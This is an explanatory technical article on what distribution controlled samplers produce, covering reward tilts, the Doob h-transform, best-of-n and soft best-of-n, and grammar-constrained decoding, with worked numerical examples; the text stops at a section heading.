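# Tilting and reweighting generative models: what distribution a controlled sampler produces

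## Target distributions, and why each sampling step must look ahead

Generative models produce random outputs, such as texts, images or molecules, that resemble their training data. Users usually want something narrower, like code that compiles, a picture of one particular animal, or an answer that a careful reader would rate highly. They can get it by training the model further or by changing how they sample from it. Both kinds of control change the probability of every possible output. Whoever proposes a control normally has a target distribution in mind, but the outputs often follow a different one, called the produced distribution.

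Most target distributions start from the base model, the trained model before any control, which gives each complete output x a probability p(x). The designer of the control multiplies p(x) by a non-negative weight and rescales so that the probabilities add to one. This operation, called a tilt, shifts probability towards outputs with high weight while keeping what the base model has right about grammar or anatomy. However, the weight is defined for finished outputs, while both main families of model build their outputs in many small steps.

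### Sampling one step at a time

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, a network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler draws one, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special end token. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities along the way:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁x₂) · …

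Models of this form are autoregressive. Sampling from one is exact and takes one network evaluation per token. Computing the probability of a given text is just as easy, but summing the probabilities of a large set of texts is harder.

A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, begins with the opposite process: take a clean sample x₀, shrink it and add Gaussian noise, so that xₜ = aₜx₀ + σₜz, where z is standard noise and σₜ grows with t. At the highest noise level almost nothing of x₀ remains, and the distribution is close to a plain Gaussian. To run the process backwards, a sampler needs the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data and points towards regions where noisy data is denser. An identity named after Tweedie connects the score to denoising:

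score(xₜ) = (aₜ · E[x₀ | xₜ] − xₜ) / σₜ²

We can therefore compute the score from a network that predicts the average clean image given a noisy one. To train it, we add known noise to real data and fit the network by least squares to recover that noise.

Samplers that use the score are either stochastic or deterministic. Stochastic samplers, of which DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic models) is the standard example, move a little along the score at each step and then add fresh noise. Deterministic samplers, such as DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), follow an ordinary differential equation in which the score has half the coefficient, and they add no noise after the start. With an exact score and infinitely small steps, both give the same distribution at every noise level, although individual samples take different paths. Real samplers use a learned score and a finite number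 of steps, so their outputs do not follow the data distribution exactly. *ENCORE* (Yu, Syed and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes p(x) to be the sampler's actual distribution, errors included, and defines its target relative to that.

### The tilt and where it comes from

Write w(x) for the weight and π(x) for the target. Then

π(x) = p(x) · w(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of p(x) · w(x) over all outputs.

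Z is the normaliser. If w(x) is 1 for outputs that satisfy a constraint and 0 for the rest, the tilt is ordinary conditioning. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, point out that this conditional distribution is the closest to the base model, in KL divergence, of all distributions that never violate the constraint. KL divergence measures in nats how far one distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are equal. For a graded preference, the usual choice is the exponential tilt, w(x) = exp(β r(x)), where r(x) is a reward and β is the tilt strength. A power tilt uses the base model's own probability as the weight, w(x) = p(x)^(α−1), so π(x) is proportional to p(x)^α. An exponent α above 1 favours outputs that were already likely.

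These are all the same operation. The power tilt is an exponential tilt with reward log p(x) and strength α − 1. Conditioning is the limit of an exponential tilt as β grows, with a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the others. If the reward is the log-probability that a classifier assigns to a label given x, β = 1 gives Bayes' rule. *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance*, an online tutorial, lists constraints, classifiers and rewards in one table and adds the most general case, in which the target can be any density that is positive only where p(x) is nonzero. The weight is then the ratio of that density to p(x).

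The exponential form follows from a trade-off. Suppose that a developer wants a distribution q with high average reward but also wants it to stay near the base model, and so maximises

J(q) = E_q[r] − KL(q‖p) / β.

Taking logarithms in the definition of π gives log π(x) = log p(x) + β r(x) − log Z. Put this into the definition of KL(q‖π) and it becomes KL(q‖p) − β E_q[r] + log Z, which rearranges to

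J(q) = (log Z) / β − KL(q‖π) / β.

Only the last term depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative, so the exponential tilt is the unique maximiser. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, identify J as the objective behind reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation, two common ways of training language models on human preferences. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, rely on another consequence of the identity, that any other q falls short of the best possible J by exactly KL(q‖π)/β. Sampling approximately from the tilt and optimising J approximately are therefore the same task.

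Two properties of the tilt make it possible to check whether a control produces it. First, outputs of equal weight keep their relative odds from the base model, because π(x)/π(x′) equals p(x)/p(x′) times w(x)/w(x′). A control that makes equally good answers less varied than they were in the base model therefore does not produce the tilt, however good the answers are. Second, the mean reward under π never falls as β increases. The first derivative of log Z with respect to β is this mean, and the second derivative is the variance of the reward under π, so the mean rises at a rate equal to the variance. It levels off once the outputs that still carry probability all have about the same reward.

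### Four outputs, two tokens

A small example shows what goes wrong when a sampler applies the weight too late. There are four possible outputs, each two tokens long. A1 and A2 begin with token A, and B1 and B2 begin with token B. The tilt strength is 1.

| Output | Base p | Reward r | Weight exp(r) | Target π | Tilting only the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.317 | 0.500 |
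| A2 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.190 | 0.300 |
| B1 | 0.15 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.259 | 0.105 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.234 | 0.095 |

The normaliser is 1.577. A1 and A2 have equal weight, so their odds stay at five to three. The mean reward rises from 0.25 under the base model to 0.73 under the target, at a KL divergence from the base model of about 0.27 nats. The reward's variance is 0.29 under the base model and 0.67 under the target, so the mean reward increases faster with β at β = 1 than at β = 0.

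When we sample one token at a time, the first token is B with probability 0.2 under the base model, but it must be B with probability 0.259 + 0.234, or about 0.49, under the target. A sampler that ignores the reward until the last step leaves this probability at 0.2, and later steps cannot change it. In the resulting distribution, shown in the last column of the table, the odds between B1 and B2 are correct, but the mean reward is only 0.30 and the KL divergence from the target is 0.18 nats. If A2 also had a reward of 1, the rule about equal weights would fail too, because the odds of A2 against B1 would depend on which other sequences shared A2's first token.

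The right correction to the first step can be read off the target. The probability of B is (0.15 × 2.718 + 0.05 × 7.389) / Z. Take out the base probability of B and this becomes

0.2 × (0.75 × 2.718 + 0.25 × 7.389) / 1.577 = 0.2 × 3.886 / 1.577 = 0.49.

The number 3.886 is the average final weight of the outputs that begin with B, when the base model writes the rest. For A the same average is 1. In general, the look-ahead function h(s) is the expected final weight, under the base model, of an output whose beginning is s. The exact rule for drawing a next token v after s is

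π(v | s) = p(v | s) · h(sv) / h(s).

h equals Z at the empty beginning and w(x) at a finished output x. Multiplying the rule's probabilities over all the steps cancels every intermediate value of h and leaves p(x) · w(x) / Z. This construction is called the Doob h-transform. For a hard constraint, h(s) is the probability that a text beginning with s ends up valid, and *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the sampling rule for this case from Bayes' rule.

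The value of h at any point is the average of its values one step later, weighted by the base probabilities. Here, 1.577 = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3.886. A sampler that can list all the next tokens therefore doesn't need to calculate the denominator separately. The sampler must exponentiate the reward before averaging it. The outputs beginning with B have a mean reward of 1.25, so averaging first would give exp(1.25) = 3.49 instead of 3.886, and B would get a probability of 0.47. As Lu notes, the two calculations agree only to first order in β, so averaging first is least accurate for strong tilts.

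In a diffusion model the partial output is a noisy image xₜ, and h(xₜ) is the expected weight of the clean image given xₜ. The noisy version of the target has density pₜ(xₜ) · h(xₜ) / Z, and the gradient of its logarithm is the base score plus the gradient of log h. *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* (2026) builds its method on this added term. In a simple example, the data are −1 or +1 with equal probability, +1 has weight 3 and −1 has weight 1, and the added noise has variance t. At xₜ = 0 the base score is zero by symmetry, and the exact correction is 0.5/t in the direction of +1. When the noise is nearly gone and the sample is close to −1, h is flat and the correction vanishes, so the correction has to come early, as with the token B. An exact sampler must also tilt the starting noise by h, but Yu and colleagues observe that the starting noise is typically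 almost independent of the final image, so h is nearly constant there.

### Why nobody can simply compute h

It is easy to compute h with four outputs, but with a real vocabulary h is a sum over every way of finishing the text. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of finding the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love", which requires summing over a number of texts that grows exponentially with the length.

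There is probably no efficient general way to compute the probability that a model's output will satisfy a constraint. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, show this even for the simple constraint "stop after exactly L tokens". They construct a model that first writes m random bits, which serve as truth values for the variables of a logical formula. If the bits make the formula true, the text ends there; otherwise, the model writes one more symbol and then ends the text. Each next-token probability is quick to compute, but the probability that the text ends right after the bits equals the number of solutions of the formula divided by 2^m. Computing it therefore means counting the solutions, a #P-complete problem with no known efficient algorithm.

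Training a new model does not avoid the difficulty either. Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, there are efficient base models and easily checked constraints for which no autoregressive model with efficiently computable next-token probabilities matches the conditional distribution. Part of the difficulty comes from the order in which the text is generated. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes documents that state a large number and then its prime factors. A program that picks the primes first can produce such documents easily, but a model writing from left to right would have to factor the number. For diffusion models, *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (2024) puts the output of a one-way function (easy to compute, hard to invert) in part of the data. A small network can represent the scores and unconditional sampling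 is provably efficient, but sampling the rest of the data given that part would mean inverting the function.

These are worst cases. A fixed opening is trivial to impose, since the sampler starts from it. If the model has bounded memory, as a finite-state Markov model does, dynamic programming can handle any constraint that a finite automaton can check. Pachet and Roy stress that language models often meet formal requirements approximately. Rohatgi and colleagues add that approximating h is sometimes feasible even when computing it exactly is not. In practice, developers estimate h, for instance by letting the base model finish many partial texts and fitting a network to the final weights.

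Small errors in the estimate can add up over a long text. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes the letters a, b and c at random and the target excludes c, so the correct sampler draws a and b with equal probability. Suppose the estimate of h is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is a. With ε = 0.1, the sampler draws a with probability 0.524 at every step. Over 1,000 letters, this raises the expected count of a from 500 to 524, a shift of about one and a half standard deviations. The distance between the produced and target distributions grows in proportion to ε times the square root of the length, until the two barely overlap. The errors build up because the estimates are inconsistent from one step to the next. If the estimates satisfy the averaging property of h exactly, they are the true h of some slightly different weight, and Rohatgi and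 colleagues show that the errors no longer build up.

### Correcting finished outputs instead

There is a way to reach the target without h, which is to let the base model finish and then use the true weight. Draw N complete outputs from p, and give each its importance weight w(x). Averages that use these weights approach averages under π as N grows, and so does a sample drawn from the N outputs in proportion to their weights. The cost shows up in how unevenly the weight falls. The effective sample size,

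(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights),

is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that the set is worth. In the four-output example, 1,000 draws at β = 1 are worth about 540. At β = 3 they are worth about 70, because some 50 draws of B2 carry 84% of the weight.

The effective sample size can be misleading in small batches, because it is calculated only from the outputs that were drawn. At β = 3, a batch of 20 draws has a 36% chance of containing no B2. A batch of seventeen A's and three B1's has an effective sample size of 4.9. Replacing one A with a B2 lowers it to 1.4, even though the batch now includes the output that makes up most of the target.

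Rejection sampling has no such finite-sample bias. It draws an output x from the base model, accepts it with probability w(x)/M, where M is a constant at least as large as any weight, and repeats until an output is accepted. Accepted outputs follow π exactly, and the acceptance rate is Z/M. In the example at β = 1, with M set to the largest weight, the rate is 0.21, or an average of 4.7 draws per accepted output. For a hard constraint, M is 1 and the acceptance rate is the probability that the base model satisfies the constraint. Kim and colleagues show that, in this case, the KL divergence of the target from the base model is minus the logarithm of the acceptance rate. If the base model satisfies the constraint once in a million attempts, the divergence is 13.8 nats and each accepted output takes a million draws on average.

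Sampling can take much more computation when h is unknown. Rohatgi and colleagues compare rejecting whole outputs with rejecting token by token under the exact h. The computation needed for whole-output rejection scales with the largest ratio of π to p over complete outputs. For token-by-token rejection, it scales with the length times the largest such ratio for a single token. In the example those ratios are 4.7 and 2.5, so rejecting token by token is hardly worthwhile. But if the ratio reaches 2 at each of 30 tokens, the ratio for the whole text can exceed a billion. Many practical methods use an approximate h to propose steps and weights to correct the result. Sequential Monte Carlo does this with a population of partial outputs.

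### Right target, right aim, enough computation

A disappointing result from a controlled sampler can have three separate causes. One is that the target was wrong, for example because the reward is only an easily computed proxy for the quality people care about. Better sampling does not fix this, because even an exact sampler reproduces the flaw in the reward.

A sampler can also miss the intended distribution because its method targets a different one. For example, tilting only the last step leaves the probability of token B at 0.2 however many outputs the user draws. Yu and colleagues make a similar criticism of guidance in diffusion models, where the usual approximations to the gradient of log h need not preserve the intended target. Some correction schemes are also biased, and running them for longer does not remove the bias.

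The last cause is that a method would converge to the target with enough computation but is given too little. Importance weighting at β = 3 with 20 draws is an example, since the same procedure gets arbitrarily close to the target with enough draws. Lu separates the two kinds of error for samplers that run a Markov chain, showing that the distance to the target is at most the sum of two distances. The first is the distance to the chain's long-run distribution, which shrinks as the chain runs. The second is the distance from that long-run distribution to the target, which stays the same however long the chain runs. In the sampler that Yu and colleagues propose, a poor estimate of h causes more rejected moves but does not change the long-run distribution, so the sampler has to run longer.

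## Best-of-n: drawing several answers and keeping the highest scored

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest control that uses a reward. The base model generates n complete outputs, a reward function scores each of them, and the sampler returns the one with the highest score. The method needs no further training and no estimate of the look-ahead function h, because it scores only complete outputs. Each answer requires n generations and n reward evaluations.

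Developers use best-of-n to improve answers directly and to make training data. Meta, for example, fine-tuned Llama 2 on outputs selected this way (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*). The usual justification for best-of-n is the objective J, which rewards a high mean score and penalises KL divergence from the base model. In experiments, best-of-n has often done at least as well on this trade-off as methods that train the model on J. The exponential tilt is the optimum of J, so it is the natural comparison for best-of-n. Best-of-n also produces a tilt of the base model, but with a different weight.

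### A tilt by rank

Suppose that no two outputs have the same reward. Let F(x) be the probability that a single base draw scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns x when all n draws score at most r(x) and at least one of them is x itself. Its probability is therefore

F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ.

If the reward is continuous, each output takes up only a tiny step in F, and the difference turns into a derivative. The base probability of x is then multiplied by

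n · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹.

The best output gets a weight of n, and an output at the median gets n/2ⁿ⁻¹. The reward affects the weight only through F, which gives an output's rank among the base model's outputs. Squaring or exponentiating a positive reward therefore leaves best-of-n unchanged, though it would greatly change the exponential tilt.

In the four-output example, best-of-4 returns A1 or A2 only if all four draws begin with A, which has probability 0.8⁴ = 0.41. It returns B2 with probability 1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.19 and B1 with the remaining 0.40. The exponential tilt at β = 1 gives 0.51 for A1 and A2 together, 0.23 for B2 and 0.26 for B1. B1 is therefore more than twice as likely as B2 under best-of-4, but only slightly more likely under the tilt. If B2's reward rose from 2 to 20, best-of-4 would still return it 19% of the time, while the tilt would return it almost every time. Best-of-n can multiply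 an output's probability by at most n, so no reward could raise B2's probability under best-of-4 above 4 × 0.05 = 0.2.

A1 and A2 have the same reward. If the sampler breaks ties at random, they keep their base odds of five to three, as they should under any tilt.

### The KL formula and its limits

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model is the average of the log-weight, log n + (n−1) log F, over the outputs that best-of-n returns. With a continuous reward, F is uniform on [0,1] for base draws, so for best-of-n it is distributed like the largest of n uniform numbers. Its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹ and the average of its logarithm is −1/n. Therefore

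KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

The formula gives 0.19 nats for n = 2, 0.64 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Several papers had treated it as exact for language models, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. They start with a model that has two equally likely outputs, with rewards 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the better output with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. As n grows, this probability approaches 1 and the divergence approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit.

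The formula never underestimates the KL divergence. To show this, we can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one per output, arranged by increasing reward and each as long as its output's probability. Drawing from the base model is then like picking a uniformly random point on the interval, and best-of-n picks n points and keeps the one furthest to the right. The formula gives the exact divergence for the position of that point, but from the output we can tell only which segment the point fell in, and discarding information can never increase a KL divergence. Almost nothing is lost when there are many short segments, but a lot is lost when there are only a few long ones. In the four-output example, best-of-4 has a true divergence of 0.37 nats, while the formula gives 0.64.

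Beirami and colleagues also bound the error. If no output has a base probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is about 0.02 nats for n = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁶. If the top-scoring output has probability ε and n is large compared with 1/ε, the error grows like log(nε). Long free-form answers usually fall under the first case, but for short answers the error appears at small n. On Google's Gemma 9B, with the model's own log-likelihood as the reward, the formula was already loose at about 20 draws for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?". The researchers say they cherry-picked the four prompts in that test. They also propose a better estimate that uses the base probability of the returned answer. Tens of thousands of random trials suggest that its average never falls below the true divergence, but they have not proved this.

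Ties in reward have the same effect as a small number of outputs. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that rewards such as the share of test cases a program passes take discrete values, so formulas for continuous rewards are approximations. If one base draw in five passes every test, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model never exceeds log 5, about 1.6 nats. Plotting reward against the formula's KL therefore makes best-of-n look worse than it is.

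Another common measure is the win rate, the probability that a best-of-n answer scores higher than a fresh answer from the base model, with ties counting as half a win. The comparison takes n + 1 draws, each equally likely to be the highest, and best-of-n uses n of them. The win rate is therefore n/(n+1) if ties are impossible and no higher otherwise. For large n it approaches 1 − ε/2. In the two-output model this limit is 0.75, because half of the base model's answers are the better output, which best-of-n can only tie.

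### The same mean reward, at what divergence?

To see how much best-of-n loses by using the wrong weight, suppose the reward is uniform on [0,1] under the base model. Best-of-4 then has a mean reward of 0.8, and an exponential tilt reaches the same mean at β ≈ 4.8. The table adds two other methods with a mean of 0.8, and its last column gives the average number of base draws per answer.

| Method | KL from base (nats) | Reward below 0.1 | Reward above 0.95 | Draws |
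|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.636 | 0.01% | 18.5% | 4 |
| Exponential tilt, by rejection | 0.617 | 0.51% | 21.5% | 4.8 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 0.618 | 0.37% | 20.9% | 4.7 |
| First draw above 0.6 | 0.916 | 0% | 12.5% | 2.5 |

The KL divergence of best-of-4 from the base model is only 0.019 nats larger than that of the exponential tilt with the same mean reward, which is the minimum possible at that reward. By the identity for J, this excess is exactly the KL divergence of best-of-4 from the tilt. At n = 16 it falls to 0.002 nats. The distributions still differ in their tails. The tilt returns answers from the bottom tenth about fifty times as often as best-of-4 does, and it also returns more answers from the very top.

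Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, get closer by making the number of draws random. Their Best-of-Poisson draws a Poisson number, adds one, and runs best-of-n with the result. Occasionally n is 1, which restores some of the low-scoring answers that best-of-4 removes. For a uniform reward, they find that the method never costs more than 0.007 nats above the exponential tilt with the same mean. (If the reward is only a proxy for quality, both can overshoot the point where quality is highest.)

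Accepting the first draw that scores above a threshold samples from the base model conditioned on exceeding that threshold. This takes fewer draws than best-of-n but moves much further from the base model, and Beirami and colleagues likewise find that it gives a worse trade-off between win rate and KL. Sampling exactly from the tilt takes only 4.8 draws on average here, but rejection sampling requires knowing the highest possible reward, which may be unknown when the reward function is a trained network.

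The rank of an output under any continuous reward is uniform on [0,1], so the table for the uniform case applies to every continuous reward if users measure success by win rate, but not if they care about the size of the reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses an example with three outputs of probability 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 returns the middle output half the time because it ranks above the worst one, even though it is only slightly better. The exponential tilt with the same mean reward, 0.24, returns the middle output 21% of the time and puts more weight on the best one. The KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.42 nats for best-of-4 and 0.21 for the tilt. In that paper's plot, best-of-n comes near the optimal trade-off between reward and divergence only at about 50 draws.

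Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, show that with a continuous reward, best-of-n equals an exponential tilt if and only if log F is a straight line in the reward, up to a highest reward b. Then F(r) = exp(β(r − b)/(n−1)), and raising it to the power n − 1 gives exp(βr) up to a constant factor. This means that b − r must follow an exponential distribution for base outputs. With finitely many outputs, the match is only approximate. For d equally likely outputs with the corresponding rewards, the KL divergence between the two distributions is about n/(8(n−2)d²), or 0.000016 for n = 10 and d = 100.

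The alternative to best-of-n is often a trained approximation to the tilt, which has its own errors. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) tested such a model on molecules. At moderate tilts, the model changed the predicted property only 50–54% as much as the exact tilt would. At stronger tilts, best-of-n on the untilted model gave a better trade-off between reward and KL, but used n times as much sampling compute. The comparison used the formula's upper bound on the KL of best-of-n, so the bound's looseness can't explain the result.

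### What happens as outputs get longer

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) compare best-of-n with the exponential tilt for long texts in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*. They assume a memoryless model, which draws each of m tokens independently from the same distribution, and a reward that is a sum over tokens. If n grows as exp(mδ) and the tilt's KL divergence from the base model is mδ, then the KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilt, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows.

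The proof uses the fact that if a mix of token frequencies is k nats away from the base frequencies, a random text has that mix with probability roughly exp(−mk). A batch of exp(mδ) texts will therefore contain the mixes within δ nats of the base frequencies and hardly any beyond. Of these mixes, best-of-n picks the one with the highest reward, which is the mix that the exponential tilt produces. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most log n = mδ from the base model, and its reward per token approaches the optimum, so the identity for J implies that the best-of-n and tilted distributions approach each other.

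Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to Markov models, in which the next token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, with a reward that sums terms from neighbouring states. We can then compute h exactly by repeatedly multiplying by one matrix, working backwards from the end of the text. The theorem again concerns the divergence per token.

Neither theorem establishes much about best-of-n as people use it. The total divergence can grow with length even if the divergence per token goes to zero. The distributions can also differ in structure. For a memoryless model and an additive reward, the exponential tilt keeps tokens independent, but best-of-n does not. In a two-token example from Yang and colleagues, each position holds the highest-reward token with probability 0.334 under best-of-2. If the positions were independent, both would hold it with probability 0.112, but the actual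 probability is 0.078. In addition, a reward for a correct proof or a working program is not a sum of local terms.

The required n is the larger obstacle. At 0.1 nats per token, a text of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 draws, and one of 1,000 tokens needs about 10⁴³. If the reward for a long text is an average over many independent tokens, it is usually close to its mean. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling* uses this to show that the number of draws needed for a fixed gain in average reward grows exponentially with length. For 1,000 tokens, each worth between 0 and 1, its bound implies that at least 336 million draws are needed for an even chance of beating the mean by 0.1. Choosing among candidates token by token would need only a few draws per step, but it requires knowing each token's reward as soon as the model writes it. For most rewards, that again means estimating h.

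The evidence for short outputs comes from simulation. Yang and colleagues randomly generated models and rewards, and found that with more than 1,000 outcomes, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilt stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats. These results may make best-of-n look closer to the tilt than it would be with other rewards, because the rewards were logarithms of random probabilities, and the logarithm of a uniform random number meets the condition for exact equality. In the three-output example, the gap at equal mean reward is already 0.21 nats with four draws.

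### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates as before, but then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(β r). At β = 0 this is a draw from the base model, and as β grows with n fixed it approaches ordinary best-of-n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes an equivalent procedure that adds independent Gumbel noise, divided by β, to each reward and keeps the candidate with the highest total. Unlike ordinary best-of-n, soft best-of-n converges to the exponential tilt as n grows with β fixed, because it is the weighted resampling of finished outputs introduced earlier.

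For finite n, the probability of returning x is

p(x) · w(x) · E[1 / (average weight of the batch)],

where w(x) = exp(β r(x)) and the batch consists of x and n − 1 other base draws. The exact tilt would divide by Z. An output with a very large weight raises the average of its own batch, so soft best-of-n returns it too rarely. In the four-output example at β = 3, where 36% of batches of 20 contain no B2, soft best-of-n returns B2 at most 64% of the time, against 84% under the tilt.

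*Soft Best-of-n Sampling* proves that the KL divergence of the exact tilt from the produced distribution is at most

log(1 + V/n), where V = (variance of w under the base model) / Z².

V also determines the effective sample size, which is about n/(1 + V) for large n. In the four-output example, the bound guarantees a divergence below 0.01 nats with about 90 candidates at β = 1 and 1,300 at β = 3. For any reward between 0 and 1, V is at most sinh²(β/2), which grows like exp(β)/4. In the worst case for such rewards, the same guarantee requires 28 candidates at β = 1, about 3,700 at β = 5 and about 550,000 at β = 10.

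The exponential growth comes from rewards that are high only on rare outputs. For the uniform reward, V grows only about as fast as β/2, and 144 candidates suffice at β = 4.8, where the worst-case bound requires 3,000. V also never exceeds 1/ε − 1, where ε is the probability of the top-scoring output. This limit is useful for short answers but not for long texts, where ε is tiny. With independent tokens and an additive reward, 1 + V is a product of one factor per token, so the number of candidates required for the guarantee again grows exponentially with the length of the text.

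With finitely many outputs, the KL divergence shrinks like 1/n² once n is large, as expanding the formula for the produced distribution shows. This contradicts the paper's additional claim that no rate better than 1/n is possible. For two equally likely outputs with rewards 0 and 1 and β = 1, direct calculation gives a divergence of 0.0066 nats at n = 4 and 0.0015 at n = 8, so it falls more than fourfold when n doubles. The bound at n = 8 is 0.026. The bound holds, so the sample sizes it gives are sufficient, but smaller ones can be enough.

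When n is too small, soft best-of-n stays too close to the base model. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that its KL divergence from the base model never exceeds that of the exact tilt with the same β. If the reward is uniform on [0, 1], the exact tilt at β = 4.8 has a mean reward of 0.8. Best-of-4 has the same mean, which is the highest that any rule for choosing among four draws can reach. Soft best-of-4 at β = 4.8 sometimes picks a lower-scored draw, so its mean is below 0.8. To reach the tilt's mean reward, a user has to draw more candidates or raise β, and raising β changes the target distribution.

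Phan and colleagues also estimate how far the method has moved from the base model. They divide each batch's weights by their sum and subtract the entropy of the result from log n. The average over many batches is an upper bound on the produced distribution's KL divergence from the base model, and it exceeds the exact tilt's divergence by less than log 2. A numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess is nearer 0.15 nats. They checked the estimate on a model with eight outcomes, where they could compute every distribution exactly. As they moved the high rewards from common outcomes to rare ones, with the base model and the range of rewards fixed, the true divergence rose and the estimate followed it closely. An older bound, which depends only on n, β and the range of rewards, stayed the same throughout and in one setting approached 12 nats.

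Some researchers use the same reweighting as a stand-in for training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats it as an idealised form of KL-regularised reinforcement learning and computes the reward and the KL divergence on each pool of sampled responses. A divergence measured against a pool of n responses cannot exceed log n, however large β is. At strong tilts, such an experiment therefore describes the best responses in the pool, which a trained model could surpass.

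## Grammar-constrained decoding: forcing valid code or structured text

Best-of-n can judge only finished outputs, but software can check a format, such as JSON or the syntax of a programming language, while the model is still writing. Developers usually describe the format with a context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules that can express nested structures such as matched brackets. At each step, a parser works out which next tokens leave a valid completion possible. The sampler sets the probability of every other token to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to add to one, and draws the next token. This procedure, called token masking, adds little to the running time, and every text the sampler finishes is valid.

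The intended target is the base model's distribution p conditioned on validity. Each valid text x should have probability p(x)/Z, where Z is the probability that the base model produces a valid text. Masking gives the valid texts different probabilities from these.

### How masking changes the odds

Let mᵢ be the total probability that the base model gives to the allowed tokens at step i. Masking divides the probability of the chosen token by mᵢ, so it produces a valid text of L tokens with probability

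q(x) = p(x) / (m₁ · m₂ · … · m_L).

The target distribution divides every text's weight by the same Z, but grammar-constrained decoding divides by a number that depends on the text. If most continuations were invalid at some step, that number is small and the text becomes too likely.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li et al., 2025) gives an example from code completion, in which a program must compute the rank of a matrix in PyTorch 2.0. The base model assigns 57% probability to `matrix_rank`, which no longer exists in that version, 19% to the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2% to the unrelated `matrix_power`. A masked sampler can still begin with "matrix", because other valid names begin that way, and it does so about 60% of the time. After "matrix_", the mask removes "rank" and with it 99.6% of the probability. The sampler must choose from the remaining 0.4%, so it produces `matrix_power`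 with probability 58% and the correct function with probability 20%. Under the target distribution, the correct function would be 96 times as likely as `matrix_power`.

Masking thus moves probability from forbidden texts to valid texts that begin the same way, however unlikely those were under the original model. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) note in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* that the distortion is worst when the model gives a forbidden token a probability near 1.

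Masking amounts to replacing the look-ahead function h, here the chance of ending up valid, with 1 wherever it is above zero. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves that a masked step is exact only if h is the same for all allowed tokens. Otherwise, the KL divergence of the masked step from the exact one is at most log Γ, where Γ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest h among the allowed tokens. The paper also proves that two grammars describing the same set of texts produce the same masks. Rewriting a grammar can therefore speed up the parser but can't reduce the distortion.

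### Seventeen valid strings

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, work through a case small enough to solve by hand. A model writes five bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. A string that starts with 1 may continue in any way, but one that starts with 0 may continue only with zeros. That leaves 16 + 1 = 17 valid strings out of 32. The base model makes them equally likely, so the target gives each a probability of 1/17.

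Masking doesn't change the first step, because both 0 and 1 can begin a valid string. If the first bit is 0, the mask allows only 0 at each of the other four steps, and the allowed mass at each is 1/2. So 00000 has probability (1/32) / (1/16) = 1/2. The other sixteen strings share the remaining half.

The total variation distance between the masked distribution and the target is 1/2 − 1/17, or about 0.44. This is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any set of outputs. The KL divergence of the masked distribution from the target is 0.75 nats. The mismatch grows with string length. With 21 bits and the same rule, masking would still return the string of zeros half the time, while the target would return it about once in a million draws.

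Plain rejection sampling reaches the target exactly and accepts 17/32 of its draws, about 0.53. Alternatively, a user can keep the masked samples and weight each by p(x)/q(x), which is the product of its allowed masses. The weight is 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for the other strings. The effective sample size is then about 0.56 per draw, so reweighting 100 masked samples is hardly better than drawing 100 unconstrained ones and discarding the invalid ones. (Particle methods apply such weights to partial texts as well.)

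Real formats can be much harder to satisfy. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write test scripts for the SQLite database engine, and only 2 of 500 samples satisfied the grammar.

### ASAp: remembering dead ends

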